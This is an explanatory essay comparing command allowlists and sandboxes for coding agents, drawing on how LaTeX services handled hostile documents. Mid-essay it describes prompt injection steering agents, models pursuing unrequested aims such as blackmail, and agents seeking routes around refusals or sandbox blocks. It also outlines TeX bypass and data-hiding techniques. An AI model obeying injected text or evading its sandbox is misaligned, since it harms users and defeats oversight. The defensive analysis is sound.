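# Command allowlists and sandboxes for AI agents that compile or run code

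## What it means to run code you do not trust

Untrusted code is code whose effects the person running it cannot vouch for, whether a person or a machine wrote it. People run a great deal of it. A website that turns uploaded files into PDFs using LaTeX, the typesetting system scientists use for their papers, carries out instructions written by its users. A programmer who builds a downloaded library runs scripts its developers wrote. Programmers have also recently begun to use coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs on a computer. The two main defences are to restrict which instructions or programs may run, or to isolate the whole process so that whatever runs can do little harm.

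### How a program gets its powers

A program on a disk does nothing until the operating system starts it as a process, a running instance with its own memory and an owner. Developers usually start programs through a shell, a text interface for typing commands. Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau (2021), in *Interlude*, a chapter of their operating-systems textbook, stress that the shell is itself an ordinary program. When someone types a command, which is a program's name plus its arguments (such as the file to work on), the shell finds the program on disk and has the operating system create a near-copy of the shell, called a child process. The child then replaces its own code with the requested program's, and the shell waits for it to finish. The shell can also feed one program's output into another, so a few simple tools can be combined in a very large number of ways.

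When one Linux process starts another, the child inherits copies of its parent's user and group identities, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks those identities when a process asks for a file or another shared resource. A few specially marked programs switch identity as they start, but an ordinary program acts as the person who launched it, and so do its own children. User accounts therefore protect people from one another, though not from the superuser, or root, an administrator's account without the usual limits. They do much less to protect people from their own programs. A stranger's script can read whatever the person who started it can read, without a stolen password or a software bug.

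The kernel relies on the processor to enforce limits. As the same textbook explains in *Mechanism*, ordinary programs run in a restricted user mode, in which the processor blocks direct access to the disk. To open a file or create a process, a program has to make a system call, using a special instruction that jumps into the kernel and raises the privilege level in the same step. The program supplies a number identifying the service it needs but cannot choose the address it jumps to, so it cannot skip a permission check. The kernel examines the number and the arguments, performs or rejects the request, and returns to user mode. A hardware timer also interrupts whatever is running every few milliseconds, so even an endless loop cannot stop the kernel from regaining control.

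Every attempt to open a file therefore passes through the kernel, whatever language the program is written in and whatever its author intended. According to the textbook, processes misbehave by design or by accident, and modern systems generally terminate them in either case.

### Compiling can amount to running

Processing a document can also mean running untrusted code. *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?* (Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla, 2010) showed this for TeX, the program underneath LaTeX. A TeX file is plain text, but it can contain instructions, called macros, that TeX has to carry out to lay out the page. The macro language is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation given enough time and memory, and macros can also read and write files.

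Compiling a hostile document with the standard TeX distributions of the time could give an attacker full control of a Windows machine and could leak information on Unix systems. The three researchers demonstrated the danger by building a virus that copied itself into a user's other TeX documents. The user only had to compile an infected file and later log in again.

All of this required only file access, without TeX's shell escape, a feature that lets a document start commands on the machine compiling it. Checkoway and colleagues did not rely on a bug in the interpreter and knew of none that would let a document break TeX's rules. They pointed out that the absence of such bugs does not protect against powers that the language grants on purpose.

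Software builds have the same property in a more open form. Cargo is the standard build tool for the programming language Rust. Rust's *Build Scripts* explains that a package may include a script, which Cargo compiles and runs just before it builds the package. The package may need the script to compile C code or find a library on the host system, but the script "may perform any number of tasks". The documentation tells authors that their scripts should not modify files outside a designated output directory, but a hostile author can ignore this rule. Cargo also hides the script's output during normal compilation, so a person who runs a build may not know that somebody else's program has run.

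### Judging the request, or limiting the reach

Fixing bugs in the interpreter does not help when the danger comes from one of its features. That left Checkoway and colleagues with two other approaches, and today's coding agents use both.

A command restriction judges what someone asks for, before it runs. It may apply to macros, to features or to commands. Its strict form is the command allowlist, a list of the commands that may run, with anything else refused or referred to a person. Its loose form is the denylist, which names the commands that may not run and does not block the rest. A sandbox limits what a process can touch, while it runs. It is an enforced boundary on the files, network and system functions that the process and its children can reach. (A container is one common way to build it.)

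Agents tend to have both permission rules and a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask, from a sandbox mode, which determines what a command can technically do. Guidance from the University of Vermont makes the same distinction for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. The agent's own process enforces the permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and all their child processes.

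The two defences fail in different ways. A command restriction is applied to a description of the action, usually a line of text, so whoever writes the rules has to predict from that line what will happen. What a build command does also depends on files that the line does not mention. According to Anthropic's documentation, one Claude Code setting matches commands by the text of the call, so it does not match a script that starts the same program internally. A sandbox requires no prediction because it checks each access as it happens. But it checks only whether the access is allowed, not what the change does, so a sandbox that allows writes to a source folder allows edits that wreck a file as well as edits that improve it.

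Many of the terms used to assess such defences come from the 1970s, when the worry was several people sharing one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles. The best known is least privilege, which requires that every program and user have only the privileges needed for the job. A program that runs with all of its owner's privileges falls far short of this. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults require a system to start with no access and grant permissions, rather than start with full access and list exceptions.

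The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is refused something that should have been permitted will soon complain, but if someone forgets to forbid something, the system works normally and the gap may go unnoticed. This clearly favours allowlists over denylists, but an allowlist of commands is fail-safe only in controlling which commands start. It doesn't restrict which files a permitted program opens once it is running.

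### The loop of a coding agent

A language model can only produce text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle used at OpenAI. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list a folder or run a test. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool requests.

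*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the same division of labour in a version that runs commands on OpenAI's servers. The model "only proposes" a call, and the platform executes it. The model can propose several commands at once, and the platform can run them in parallel.

A command always exists as text before it runs. Developers put the command gate at this point. The gate is the part of an agent that reads a proposed command and either allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. If the gate allows the command, a process starts with whatever privileges and sandbox the agent has arranged for it. On a developer's own machine, the agent usually works in a workspace, the project folder it is allowed to use.

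Besides issuing commands, an agent writes and edits code on the user's machine, and Bolin notes that this code is often its main output. The agent will very likely try to build or test that code a few steps later, and then the same model has written both the command and the program it runs.

### Why a model's code might do harm

A stranger's LaTeX package, the older case of untrusted code, is a useful baseline. Its author wrote it in advance, knowing little about the machines it would run on. Everyone who downloads it gets the same text, and a suspicious user can read it before compiling. How code from a model differs from such a package depends on why the code is harmful.

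The most ordinary reason to distrust an agent's code is that the agent may have made an honest mistake. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Agentic AI Security* that an agent can take dangerous actions with no attacker present, because a request was unclear or because a long conversation gradually changed the agent's behaviour. They class this as unintentional prompt injection, but "mistake" seems the plainer word, since nobody has injected anything. A fairly crude barrier may catch most of these accidents, because nobody is searching for a gap in it. But the agent's command is less tested than a popular package, which other people have usually compiled many times, because the model has just written it for this folder and nobody has ever run it.

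Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that steers it to act against its user's wishes. It works because the agent loop puts the contents of a file or web page into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to work out which sentences are instructions to it. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the person typing to the agent is the attacker, from indirect injection, in which the attacker supplies something the agent reads. The indirect kind matters more for someone running an agent on their own machine. The survey cites work in which attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded about half the time against eight purpose-built defences. As with the LaTeX package, the attacker is a malicious stranger, but one who no longer has to write any code. A few sentences of English may be enough, because the model turns them into commands that suit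 the machine, so scanning the incoming material for dangerous code could find nothing.

The remaining possibility is that the model pursues something its user did not ask for, with no outsider involved. The survey gives this one sentence, on Anthropic's finding that models with some autonomy resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage to fulfil their goals. The finding shows that this can happen, but not how often a coding agent would misuse a shell. This case differs most from that of the package, because there is no foreign text to find or suspicious sender to block, and the model has legitimate access to the project. The model can also adjust after a failure, because the error from a failed command goes into the prompt for its next attempt, whereas a package that fails to do damage is not revised unless its author hears about it and writes another. For example, Anthropic's documentation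 says that when Claude Code's sandbox stops a network connection, the result names the blocked host.

That feedback is also present in the other cases. A model with no bad aim may look for a way around a refusal because the refusal gets in the way of its task. An outside observer can find it very hard to tell which of these explanations is behind a given command.

Motive matters when choosing a defence because it affects how much pressure the defence must bear. Saltzer and Schroeder refused to count features that only prevent mistakes as protection. They wrote that such features may make it likely that any breach is deliberate, but that it would be wrong to say they provide security. An "are you sure?" prompt is worth having against accidents, but a defence against an injected instruction, or a model with an aim of its own, has to hold while something actively tries alternatives.

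### What to ask of a defence

*Basic Principles of Information Protection* describes three categories of violation that also apply to running untrusted code: reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and preventing a legitimate user from accessing it. "Without authority" means against the wishes of the person who controls the information, so an agent's accident counts as much as an attack. A defence may work well against one category and badly against another. For example, removing a process's network connection makes it hard for the process to send a secret out, but it can still delete the only copy of a thesis.

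Protections have to leave the agent able to do its work, because a machine that refuses every command is safe but useless. OpenAI says it wants Codex to be productive inside a bounded environment, where everyday low-risk actions meet no friction and riskier ones stop for review. Ease of use also affects safety. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their principles because a protection works only if people apply it routinely and correctly. Coding agents generally come with a setting that turns the protections off, and a developer who has had to approve forty harmless commands in an afternoon has a reason to use it.

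To prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, one would have to show that one had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody manages this, so every defence rests on assumptions, and defences can be compared by how many they make and how easily someone could check them. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple because a mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, so somebody has to find it by inspection. A command allowlist depends on its author having understood everything that the permitted programs can do, with any arguments and in any combination. A sandbox depends on a correct kernel, a correctly drawn boundary, and the process actually starting inside it.

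## How LaTeX services restricted what a document could do

Online LaTeX services had to deal with untrusted code early because they compile files from strangers. An operator can filter the macros in the submitted text, limit which files TeX may open while it runs, and control which other programs a document can start through shell escape.

### Filtering macros in the submitted text

In their 2010 study, Checkoway and colleagues tested 13 of these services, known as previewers. Six displayed a single equation, six compiled a whole document, and the last, the Open University's MathTran, had an unusual design. The researchers tried nine techniques on each. Seven tried to make a document read a file on the server and print its contents in the output, and two tried to tie up the server's processor with an endless loop. Because these were live sites, the researchers read only harmless files, such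 as the one that holds the machine's name, and did not try to write any.

Ten of the 13 previewers failed at least eight of the nine tests. The researchers could read files on 11, though on mathURL they could read only their own input and the files LaTeX had just produced. Many of the equation previewers had filters that removed or rejected macros the previewers' developers considered dangerous, but every equation previewer failed to block the same built-in TeX instruction for opening a file.

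An operator could fix that omission by adding a name to the denylist. The more basic problem is that a filter searches for names, and a TeX document can change how names are written. TeX gives every character a category, and a document can reassign these categories so that an ordinary letter can introduce a macro, as the backslash normally does. TeX also accepts a numeric code in place of a character, and it can assemble a macro's name from pieces while it runs.

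A document can change the rules by which TeX reads it, but a filter still reads the text by the usual rules. To find out which macros a document will use, the filter would have to do most of what TeX does. Since the language is Turing-complete, no filter can identify them correctly for every document. MetaPost, a companion language for drawing figures, has the same problem more directly, because a program can compute the text of a figure's label. Checkoway and colleagues pointed out that to clean such a label, a service would have to analyse how data flow through the whole program and prove that nothing harmful could end up in the label.

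A blocklist also has to include many macros. The core of LaTeX alone defined seven for reading in a file, and packages add others. A package for printing source code, for example, can display any text file. An allowlist would be safer because it would block any macro left off the list, but the researchers thought it would be difficult to build and verify. The filter would still have to recognise macros in unfamiliar spellings, and a useful service would need a very long list.

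mathURL redefined two file-reading macros inside TeX so that they returned the text they were given. This was better than searching the text for forbidden macros, because disguising the name of a redefined macro achieves nothing. TeX resolves the disguise and arrives at the harmless definition. However, mathURL redefined the wrong macros. According to Checkoway and colleagues, most of the file-reading attacks would have failed if it had redefined a more basic macro on which LaTeX's other input macros depend.

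MathTran took this approach much further. It used a reimplementation of TeX's basic macro set that blocked everything not meant for typesetting, and it passed all nine tests. The researchers could escape the math mode in which the service placed a user's text, but this gave them no access to files. They judged MathTran the most secure previewer in the study.

Restricting a language can work, but MathTran only had to set formulas, which takes a limited vocabulary, none of which needs to open a file. A service that compiles whole papers has to accept packages, which use the same features that make TeX hard to filter. When the researchers reported their findings, the operators all responded well, and several changed their security policy or took their previewer down.

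### Limiting which files TeX can open

A check inside TeX avoids the problem of disguised macros because it happens when TeX is about to open a file, and by then it doesn't matter how the document spelled the request. TeX distributions for Unix-like systems had one setting for reading files and another for writing them, each with three levels. The loosest allowed any file. The middle level refused hidden files, which often hold configuration. The strictest, called "paranoid", also refused parent folders and most absolute paths. By default, writing was set to the strictest level and reading to the loosest.

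In 2005, Küster, in *Bug#316154*, passed on a request to change this default from a user of Debian, a Linux distribution. The user had noticed that any LaTeX code could read whatever the person compiling it could read, including private login keys. Five years later, Checkoway and colleagues found that reading was still unrestricted by default. They considered the strict setting more promising than filters, but each TeX distribution had to implement it correctly, and MiKTeX, the main distribution for Windows, had no equivalent.

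ScribTeX, one of the services for whole documents, combined the paranoid setting with an operating-system jail that confined TeX to a small set of files. None of the seven file-reading tests succeeded against ScribTeX. Because it used both measures, the study cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers still saw value in the jail because it does not depend on the details of TeX and builds on existing work on isolating processes. Both loop tests succeeded, but a timeout of several seconds kept the damage small.

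Limits on writing files can also be insufficient even when they work correctly. TeX has to write its output somewhere, so even the paranoid setting allows a document to create files in the current folder. Checkoway and colleagues warned that if a service compiles in a folder that its web server also publishes, a document might leave a script there for the server to run. They did not test this on live sites. The fault would lie in the choice of folder, since TeX cannot detect that the web server publishes it.

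The file settings also did not restrict network access. Freexian's *ELA-1225-1 texlive-bin security update* (2024) describes a vulnerability, registered in 2023, that let a document make arbitrary network requests under the default settings. This was possible because TeX gave documents full access to a networking library, as its documentation said.

The strict reading setting could also break legitimate work. In Adrian's *Why is `openin_any = p` restricting access to packages in TEXMFDIST?*, a user reported that almost any document with packages failed to compile because TeX could not read files from its own installation.

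In January 2026 the developers of TeX Live, the most common distribution on Linux, disabled the setting. TeX Live (2026) now allows every filename to be read, whatever value the operator has chosen. According to the release notes in Preining (2026), *TeX Live 2026 released*, no value except the unrestricted one "was ever useful (or used)", as far as anyone knew. However, ScribTeX used the paranoid value, and GCVE's *CVE-2015-0933* (2015), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a file-reading flaw in the online editor ShareLaTeX that affected installations without that value. An operator who relies on the setting and upgrades to TeX Live 2026 will lose the protection and may well not notice, because every legitimate document will still compile.

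### A list of permitted programs

Shell escape, which lets a LaTeX document start other programs, was originally either off or unrestricted. Neither setting suited an author who only wanted to convert an image or sort an index. In 2009 TeX Live introduced a restricted mode, in which a document could start only the programs on a list. This is the kind of command allowlist that coding agents now use. TeX Live turned restricted mode on by default, whereas earlier releases had left shell escape off.

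The test version of July 2009 listed 25 programs, among them an image converter, a plotting program and several variants of TeX itself. According to a comment in the configuration file, the list was not fully secure but was much better than unrestricted mode. Heiko Oberdiek, who maintained one of the 25 programs, argued in *Security issues for restricted shell escape* (2009) that the restricted setting was hardly better than none, because many of the listed programs could run arbitrary other programs. In the plainest case, a document could start a second copy of TeX with the restriction switched off, and that copy could then run any program. The list did not prevent this, because it checked only the program's name, and TeX was permitted.

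By August the list had improved, but Oberdiek (2009), in *epstopdf.sty 2008 vs 2009*, still found at least two TeX variants on it that allowed the same thing. He wrote that if they had to stay, the check would also have to examine their arguments. That was awkward because TeX accepted several spellings of the same option, including abbreviations. A check for only the full spelling would miss the others, much as the previewers' filters had missed unfamiliar spellings of macros.

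Oberdiek also set out what a safe list would need. The program that starts must be the intended one, not a file of the same name that an attacker has placed in the working folder. Someone must check whether each program proposed for the list can run arbitrary commands. They must also consider where the programs write files, because most of them don't apply TeX's limits on writing, and a copy of TeX started by another copy may not inherit those limits.

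In March 2011, Golde announced in Debian's *tex-common security update* that Mathias Svensson had found the default list insecure, because a malicious document could run arbitrary code when a person or an automated service compiled it. Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, issued a similar notice, which Packet Storm reproduced. According to Debian's *CVE-2011-1400*, the problem affected the then-current Debian release and two Ubuntu releases. The previous Debian release was safe because it had shell escape turned off, so the change to an allowlist had left users who never needed an external program less secure.

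### When a listed program can start others

MetaPost was on the first list and stayed there for a long time. Checkoway and colleagues had already described it in 2010 as extremely powerful, and the one MetaPost previewer they tested let them read and write files. In December 2016, Karl Berry, who maintained the list, told everyone who packaged TeX to remove MetaPost from it, in *texmf.cnf/shell_escape_commands/!mpost*, but preferred not to write out the reason. Debian's *texlive-base security update* of 2017 explained in general terms that MetaPost allowed a document to specify further programs to run. Red Hat recorded the same flaw in Nemec (2017), *CVE-2016-10243 texlive*, rated it medium and closed the report without a fix.

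Oberdiek had reported essentially the same thing about a different program, TeX, in 2009. The configuration file quoted in Gregorio (2017), *texosquery and shell escape*, shows that the list had shrunk to eight names by April 2017.

MetaPost returned to the allowlist in a reduced form. Its developers had given it a restricted mode, and Yamashita (2017), in *Add rmpost in shell_escape_commands ??*, asked for a separate command that would always start MetaPost in that mode. Because an allowlist identifies programs by name, the safe use needed its own name to be allowed without the unsafe ones. Berry (2018), replying in the same thread, added the new command to the list. Asked whether this was safe, he answered that he hoped so, "though I did not do any serious testing".

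TeX and Lua, the scripting language inside one of TeX's variants, were harder to restrict. Berry (2016), in *running tex and lua under restricted shell escape*, considered what it would take to add them to the list of allowed commands. For TeX, someone would have to disable the option that lifts the restriction, enforce the strict limit on writing files regardless of what the first copy of TeX allowed, and probably create a restricted version of each variant. For Lua, someone would have to block library loading and arbitrary file access, "and who knows what else (not me)".

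Smaller programs could qualify with some work. In 2015 the developers of a program for typesetting Gregorian chant asked what they had to do. Berry answered that the program should check every file it reads or writes against TeX Live's own permission rules. In *requirements for addition in shell_escape_commands*, Roux (2015) considered building those checks into the program or putting them in a separate wrapper. If they were built in, users who installed a newer copy from elsewhere would have an unchecked program under a permitted name. An allowlist of names permits any program with a listed name, including versions that nobody has reviewed. Springuel (2016) noted in *Adding programs to shell_escape_commands* that the chant program joined the list that year.

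The most instructive failure, in 2024, involved extractbb, a command that reports an image's dimensions and had been on the allowlist since at least 2017. The command was another name for a much larger program that also converts TeX's output to PDF, and whose function depends on how it is started. A document could use the permitted name to run the larger program, which could then run arbitrary commands. Berry (2024) removed extractbb from the list in late June, in *no extractbb in restricted mode*.

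Two days later, Berry (2024) restored extractbb behind a wrapper written by Max Chernoff (*extractbb.lua wrapper for safety*). The wrapper always starts the larger program in its image-measuring role and further restricts which files it can open. According to a comment in the code, the wrapper can adjust only paths and arguments, so it cannot make an arbitrary program safe. The wrapper worked here because the program could be fixed in one role that was both useful and harmless.

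By November Chernoff had also rewritten the tool from scratch. According to the notes in Berry (2024), *extractbb lua reimplementation, with TEXLIVE_EXTRACTBB envvar*, the new version runs most of its code in a small Lua sandbox, checks each file with TeX's permission functions and starts no other programs. Chernoff also noted that nobody else had reviewed the code and that the modules it used might have flaws. The wrapper stayed the default for the time being. Both versions set TeX's reading limit to its middle level, a setting that TeX Live disabled in 2026. Unless someone has since replaced those checks, they now let every file through.

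A list of this kind is secure only if each program on it is safe with every argument it accepts, not just in the use for which it was listed. TeX, MetaPost and extractbb each had an ordinary use and a feature that could start other programs, and listing them allowed both. The maintainers' criteria, as Berry (2025) reworded them, address this by requiring that a listed program write no files or respect strict limits on writing, and that it have no feature for invoking arbitrary other programs and no known exploitable bugs. The comment calls the listed programs "as safe as any we know", which is a modest claim and probably the right one. Someone has to establish that each program has no dangerous feature, and the ones in MetaPost and extractbb took years to find.

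Even a carefully chosen list of allowed programs can be bypassed if the code that enforces it is flawed. *Fixed shell-escape bypass* (Scarso, 2025) corrected one such flaw in LuaTeX, a variant of TeX that includes Lua.

### Deciding what to add

The maintainers have kept adding programs to the list. In October 2023, Berry added two scripts after an analysis on a private security mailing list (*add memoize-extract.pl and .py to shell_escape_commands*). In September 2024, after several reviews, Berry added a program that colours source code (*latexminted is safe for shell_escape_commands, as far as we know*). This addition shows the best argument for having a list, which is that allowing a narrow program can remove someone's reason for turning the protection off altogether. Documents that coloured their source code had previously needed unrestricted shell escape, and the TeX Users Group announced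 in *TeX Live 2025* (2025) that they no longer did.

Such a decision can be hard even when the program starts no other programs, as a debate earlier in 2024 showed. LaTeX's developers wanted a tool that would let a document list the files in a folder. A program already on the list did this, but it needed Java, which many users did not have. Jonathan Fine worried that a document from a stranger could leak information about the machine through the finished PDF, and perhaps reveal an unpatched vulnerability. He cited a 2021 study that had retested LaTeX services. Wright (2024), in *texlua-based tool and restricted shell escape*, replied that the tool would have access only to the working folder, and that anyone especially concerned could edit the list.

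Preining (2024) agreed with Berry that there was no problem in principle. Wagner (2024) had already disabled shell escape entirely. The list gives the programs' names but not their full paths, so a malicious program with a permitted name might run in place of the real one. Oberdiek had raised this danger 15 years before. Berry was not especially confident in the new Lua protections that the tool would depend on. He wrote, in a message quoted by Wright, that he wouldn't be surprised if there was "some nefarious way to get around" them.

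The maintainers also had to decide whether the tool should list hidden files. On 7 March, Berry (2024, *System queries with Lua*) could not envision any particular security problem with listing their names, since the Java tool already did so. Two days later he asked what good could come of it and thought it would only make things easier for "bad guys", though he would not have rejected the tool over this. The question had no clear technical answer, because a list of filenames can be harmless on a laptop but revealing on a server, and the same rule had to cover both.

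Berry also said that the code for handling quotation marks around shell escape was so tangled that he was afraid to change it, and that it had never had comprehensive tests. The code fell short of the small, simple mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

The developers settled on a very limited tool. The LaTeX Project's *The l3sys-query script* (2024) describes two queries. One gives the location of the working folder, and the other lists files in it or in its subfolders. The tool leaves out hidden files and returns nothing for paths outside the working folder. It does less than the Java program, partly because the developers added only functions that someone had a definite use for. Its narrow scope makes it much easier to review than a general program with a safe mode.

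These additions brought the list from eight names in 2017 to 13. The same 13 appear in the August 2026 configuration file for ConTeXt, another typesetting system within TeX Live. In that file, from *ConTeXt Packaging Scripts*, Hagen and Chernoff (2026) call the list a "convenience feature only", state in capitals that it is not a security feature, and warn users not to compile untrusted ConTeXt documents without an external sandbox. The warning does not apply directly to LaTeX, because it is partly specific to ConTeXt, which by default ignores the list and lets documents run anything. Still, people who know these 13 programs well chose not to present a list of them as a defence against untrusted documents.

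### A flaw outside the compiler

Even a perfect list would restrict only what happens once TeX is running. An online service also has to store a user's files, keep track of their names and start the compiler. ShareLaTeX, a collaborative editor, had a flaw in this surrounding code. The CERT Coordination Center's *ShareLaTeX vulnerable to remote command execution and information disclosure* (2015) reported that the service did not properly filter a shell special character out of file names, so a user could run commands on the server through the name of a file. Neither turning off shell escape nor choosing macros carefully, as MathTran did, would have prevented this, because the flaw was not in TeX.

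The same notice covered the file-reading flaw, which let a document include any file on the server by giving its full path. A new version of ShareLaTeX fixed the handling of file names but not the file-reading flaw, for which CERT advised operators to change their LaTeX configuration. An attacker needed an account to use either flaw, but could register with only an email address. Commands run through a file name had the permissions of the ShareLaTeX process, so the harm they could do depended on what the operator had allowed that process to access.

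## How LaTeX services isolated the whole compile

Overleaf, a widely used online LaTeX editor, joined with ShareLaTeX in 2017, and its current software developed from ShareLaTeX's code. ScribTeX had combined a jail with TeX's strict file limits, but Overleaf leaves TeX's features switched on and relies on isolation. It runs each compile in a container, a sandbox that gives a process its own view of the system while sharing the host's kernel.

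### One compile on Overleaf

Overleaf's *Microservices* describes how Server Pro, the edition that organisations install on their own machines, compiles a project. When an author asks for a PDF, the web server collects up to 7 MB of the project's text and passes it to a separate compile service. The compile service clears the project's folder, writes the text into it and adds the images and other binary files. It then makes sure that a container exists with the right settings, including the author's chosen version of TeX. The container's name includes project and user identifiers, so two people working on the same paper get different containers.

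The compile service starts the container and runs TeX inside it, along with any helper programs, such as the one that sorts the bibliography. The service collects up to 2 MB of the messages these programs print, and each compile has a time limit. It then copies the output to a new folder with a partly random name, and the author's browser downloads the PDF and the log from there. After a failure or a timeout, the service deletes the files it had kept to speed up the next compile, since they may be corrupted.

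Overleaf built it this way because many LaTeX documents need to run, or can run, arbitrary shell commands as they compile. According to Overleaf's *Sandboxed Compiles*, each container has limited capabilities that are not shared with any other user or project, and it has no access to outside resources such as the host's network. A document can therefore run a plotting program or its own script without Overleaf having to check first that it is safe.

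Isolating the whole compile makes most of the work that went into TeX Live's list of permitted programs unnecessary. A flaw like the one in extractbb gives an attacker nothing new on a service where documents can already run commands. Server Pro can offer TeX Live releases going back to 2014, including some from before several repairs to the list. A service that relied on the list could not safely offer those older releases.

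Containers also have to start quickly, because authors recompile often. In John (2018), *Happy Birthday! 5 Years of Docker at Overleaf*, a member of the Overleaf team compares them with virtual machines, which run a whole operating system and can take a while to boot. With Docker, a common program for running containers, Overleaf could create and remove a container within 100 milliseconds. Each container had a full TeX Live installation with over 4,000 packages.

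At that time, every compile got a new container. According to the current Server Pro documentation, the service now leaves the stopped container in place and removes it after 24 hours. After a successful compile, the next one normally rewrites only the documents that have changed. Something left over from one compile could therefore affect the same user's next compile of the same project, but the isolation between users is unchanged.

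The compile service needs much more access than the documents it handles. It creates containers by sending commands to Docker through the Docker socket, which the operator has to make available inside Overleaf's main container. Any program that can use the socket can start containers on the host, so the design depends on keeping documents out of the main container.

### Compiling without the sandbox

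Only Server Pro has an option for sandboxed compiles. In the free Community Edition, the compile service runs TeX as an ordinary child process.

Overleaf says that with the option turned off, Server Pro runs compiles side by side in the main container and gives users full read and write access to the container's files, network and environment variables, which hold the server's settings. A user could therefore compile a document that reads or changes another user's unpublished paper. The Community Edition presumably has the same exposure, since its compiles don't have their own containers either.

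In this arrangement, a container still separates Overleaf from the rest of the machine. But it holds both the untrusted document and everything an attacker might use the document to steal, so it does little to protect users from one another.

An installation without the sandbox may suit a small research group whose members trust each other. But they will compile templates and packages that strangers wrote, so that trust is not quite enough. With the sandbox off, Server Pro also falls back on a basic TeX Live with few packages, and Overleaf warns that many documents will probably fail to compile.

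### The test of 2021

In *Can You Accept LaTeX Files from Strangers?* (2021), Lacombe, Masalygina and colleagues repeated and extended the 2010 study on newer services. They tested five online editors: Overleaf, Papeeria, Authorea, CoCalc (a workspace for calculation as well as writing) and PLMlatex, which the French national research centre CNRS ran on ShareLaTeX's software. They also tested two archives that compile submitted papers, arXiv, the largest preprint server, and the French archive HAL.

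The researchers wrote a LaTeX package that looked for 16 kinds of information about the machine compiling it, including user names, outdated software, network settings and passwords. They first tried a version written partly in Lua, then used a version without Lua on services that did not support it.

The package took whatever data it found and hid it in the finished PDF, where a reader would not see it. Someone attacking an online editor doesn't need to hide the data, because they can download the PDF themselves. Hiding it matters more when an innocent author compiles a stranger's template and publishes the result, because the attacker can then collect the data from the published paper. None of the seven services seemed to be trying to prevent this, though HAL's output format happened to block the researchers' preferred hiding method.

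All seven services had some defence against hostile documents. The table shows which features each service let documents use, whether the researchers found a sandbox, and what the package obtained.

| Service | Shell escape | File access | LuaTeX | Sandbox | Information obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overleaf | open | open | open | Docker | user names, system, processor, outdated software |
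| Papeeria | open | open | open | Docker | the same, plus host names and network protocols |
| CoCalc | open | open | open | Kubernetes | user names, system, outdated software, running services, host names, network protocols, routing, server configuration |
| PLMlatex | closed | open | open | none | user names, system, network interfaces, host names, network protocols, server configuration |
| Authorea | closed | closed | closed | unknown | nothing |
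| HAL | closed | closed | closed | unknown | nothing |
| arXiv | closed | closed | closed | unknown | nothing |

(Kubernetes is a system for managing containers across many machines.)

PLMlatex fared worst. It had disabled shell escape but still let documents read files on the server. The researchers read a file that contained the server's network address, then looked up the address in a public search engine for internet-connected machines to find out what web server software it ran. From this they guessed where the software kept its configuration and read that too, all without running any commands. The 2015 notice about ShareLaTeX had described the same class of flaw.

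CoCalc disclosed more kinds of information than PLMlatex did, as expected of a service that gives its users a shell. But which machine the information describes matters more than the number of items. PLMlatex disclosed details of the server itself. Lacombe and colleagues considered most of what they got from the three sandboxed services of little use, and wrote that it revealed nothing about the underlying system.

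That last claim is probably a little too strong. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel and processor, so a document compiled inside one can read the real machine's kernel version and processor type. The researchers themselves noted that a document could identify its sandbox, which would help an attacker who knew how to escape that product. None of the seven services revealed any passwords.

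Overleaf had also left some basic networking commands out of its containers, perhaps as an extra precaution, but had included a Python interpreter. On its own, leaving out commands would be a weak restriction, because a Python program can do much of what they do. This matters less inside a sandbox, whose limits also apply to Python.

The researchers obtained nothing from Authorea, HAL or arXiv, which the study says blocked all file input and output. But LaTeX has to open its own packages, and arXiv tells authors how to include other files from their submission, so the block presumably covered only files outside the submission and the TeX installation.

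### Do the results support the advice?

Lacombe and colleagues concluded that LaTeX services should always compile in a sandbox. They argued that listing every potentially dangerous command is hard, and that a sandbox gives the strongest protection while still letting users run whatever they need.

The researchers' own results support restrictions more than this suggests. Of the four services that restricted documents, three disclosed nothing, while every sandboxed service disclosed something. The paper's introduction says that the researchers could still obtain sensitive information from services that used only restrictions, but PLMlatex is the only example. It failed because it left open a whole category of access that Checkoway and colleagues had written about at length 11 years earlier, not because it missed an obscure macro. The test therefore shows that closing shell escape alone is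 not enough, but it provides little evidence against closing every kind of access.

However, restrictions alone may not explain the three clean results. The researchers' documents could not read anything that would have shown whether Authorea, HAL and arXiv also used a sandbox. arXiv's developers had been working on a Docker-based compile service since 2018, so arXiv may already have been compiling in a container as well.

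The test was also fairly undemanding for both defences. The researchers gathered information but did not try to leave a container, alter another user's files or tie up the processor, so the sandboxed services passed without anyone attacking the sandbox. The restricted services faced documents mostly prepared in advance, which are easier to withstand than a determined attacker searching for a macro the operator overlooked.

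Seven services is a small sample, and they had different purposes. An archive needs to turn a finished paper into a PDF and can tell the author to fix whatever doesn't compile, while CoCalc exists so that people can run programs. Differences between the services may therefore reflect their purposes as much as the quality of their defences.

The better case for the advice is that a properly drawn boundary limits the harm when an operator misjudges what documents will do inside it. When PLMlatex's operators overlooked file access, strangers could read the real server's configuration. Documents on Overleaf could also read files and run commands, but mostly within a container that held a copy of TeX. But the operator then depends on somebody else's product, as Lacombe and colleagues acknowledged, and a flaw in Docker or the kernel could expose every service that uses it.

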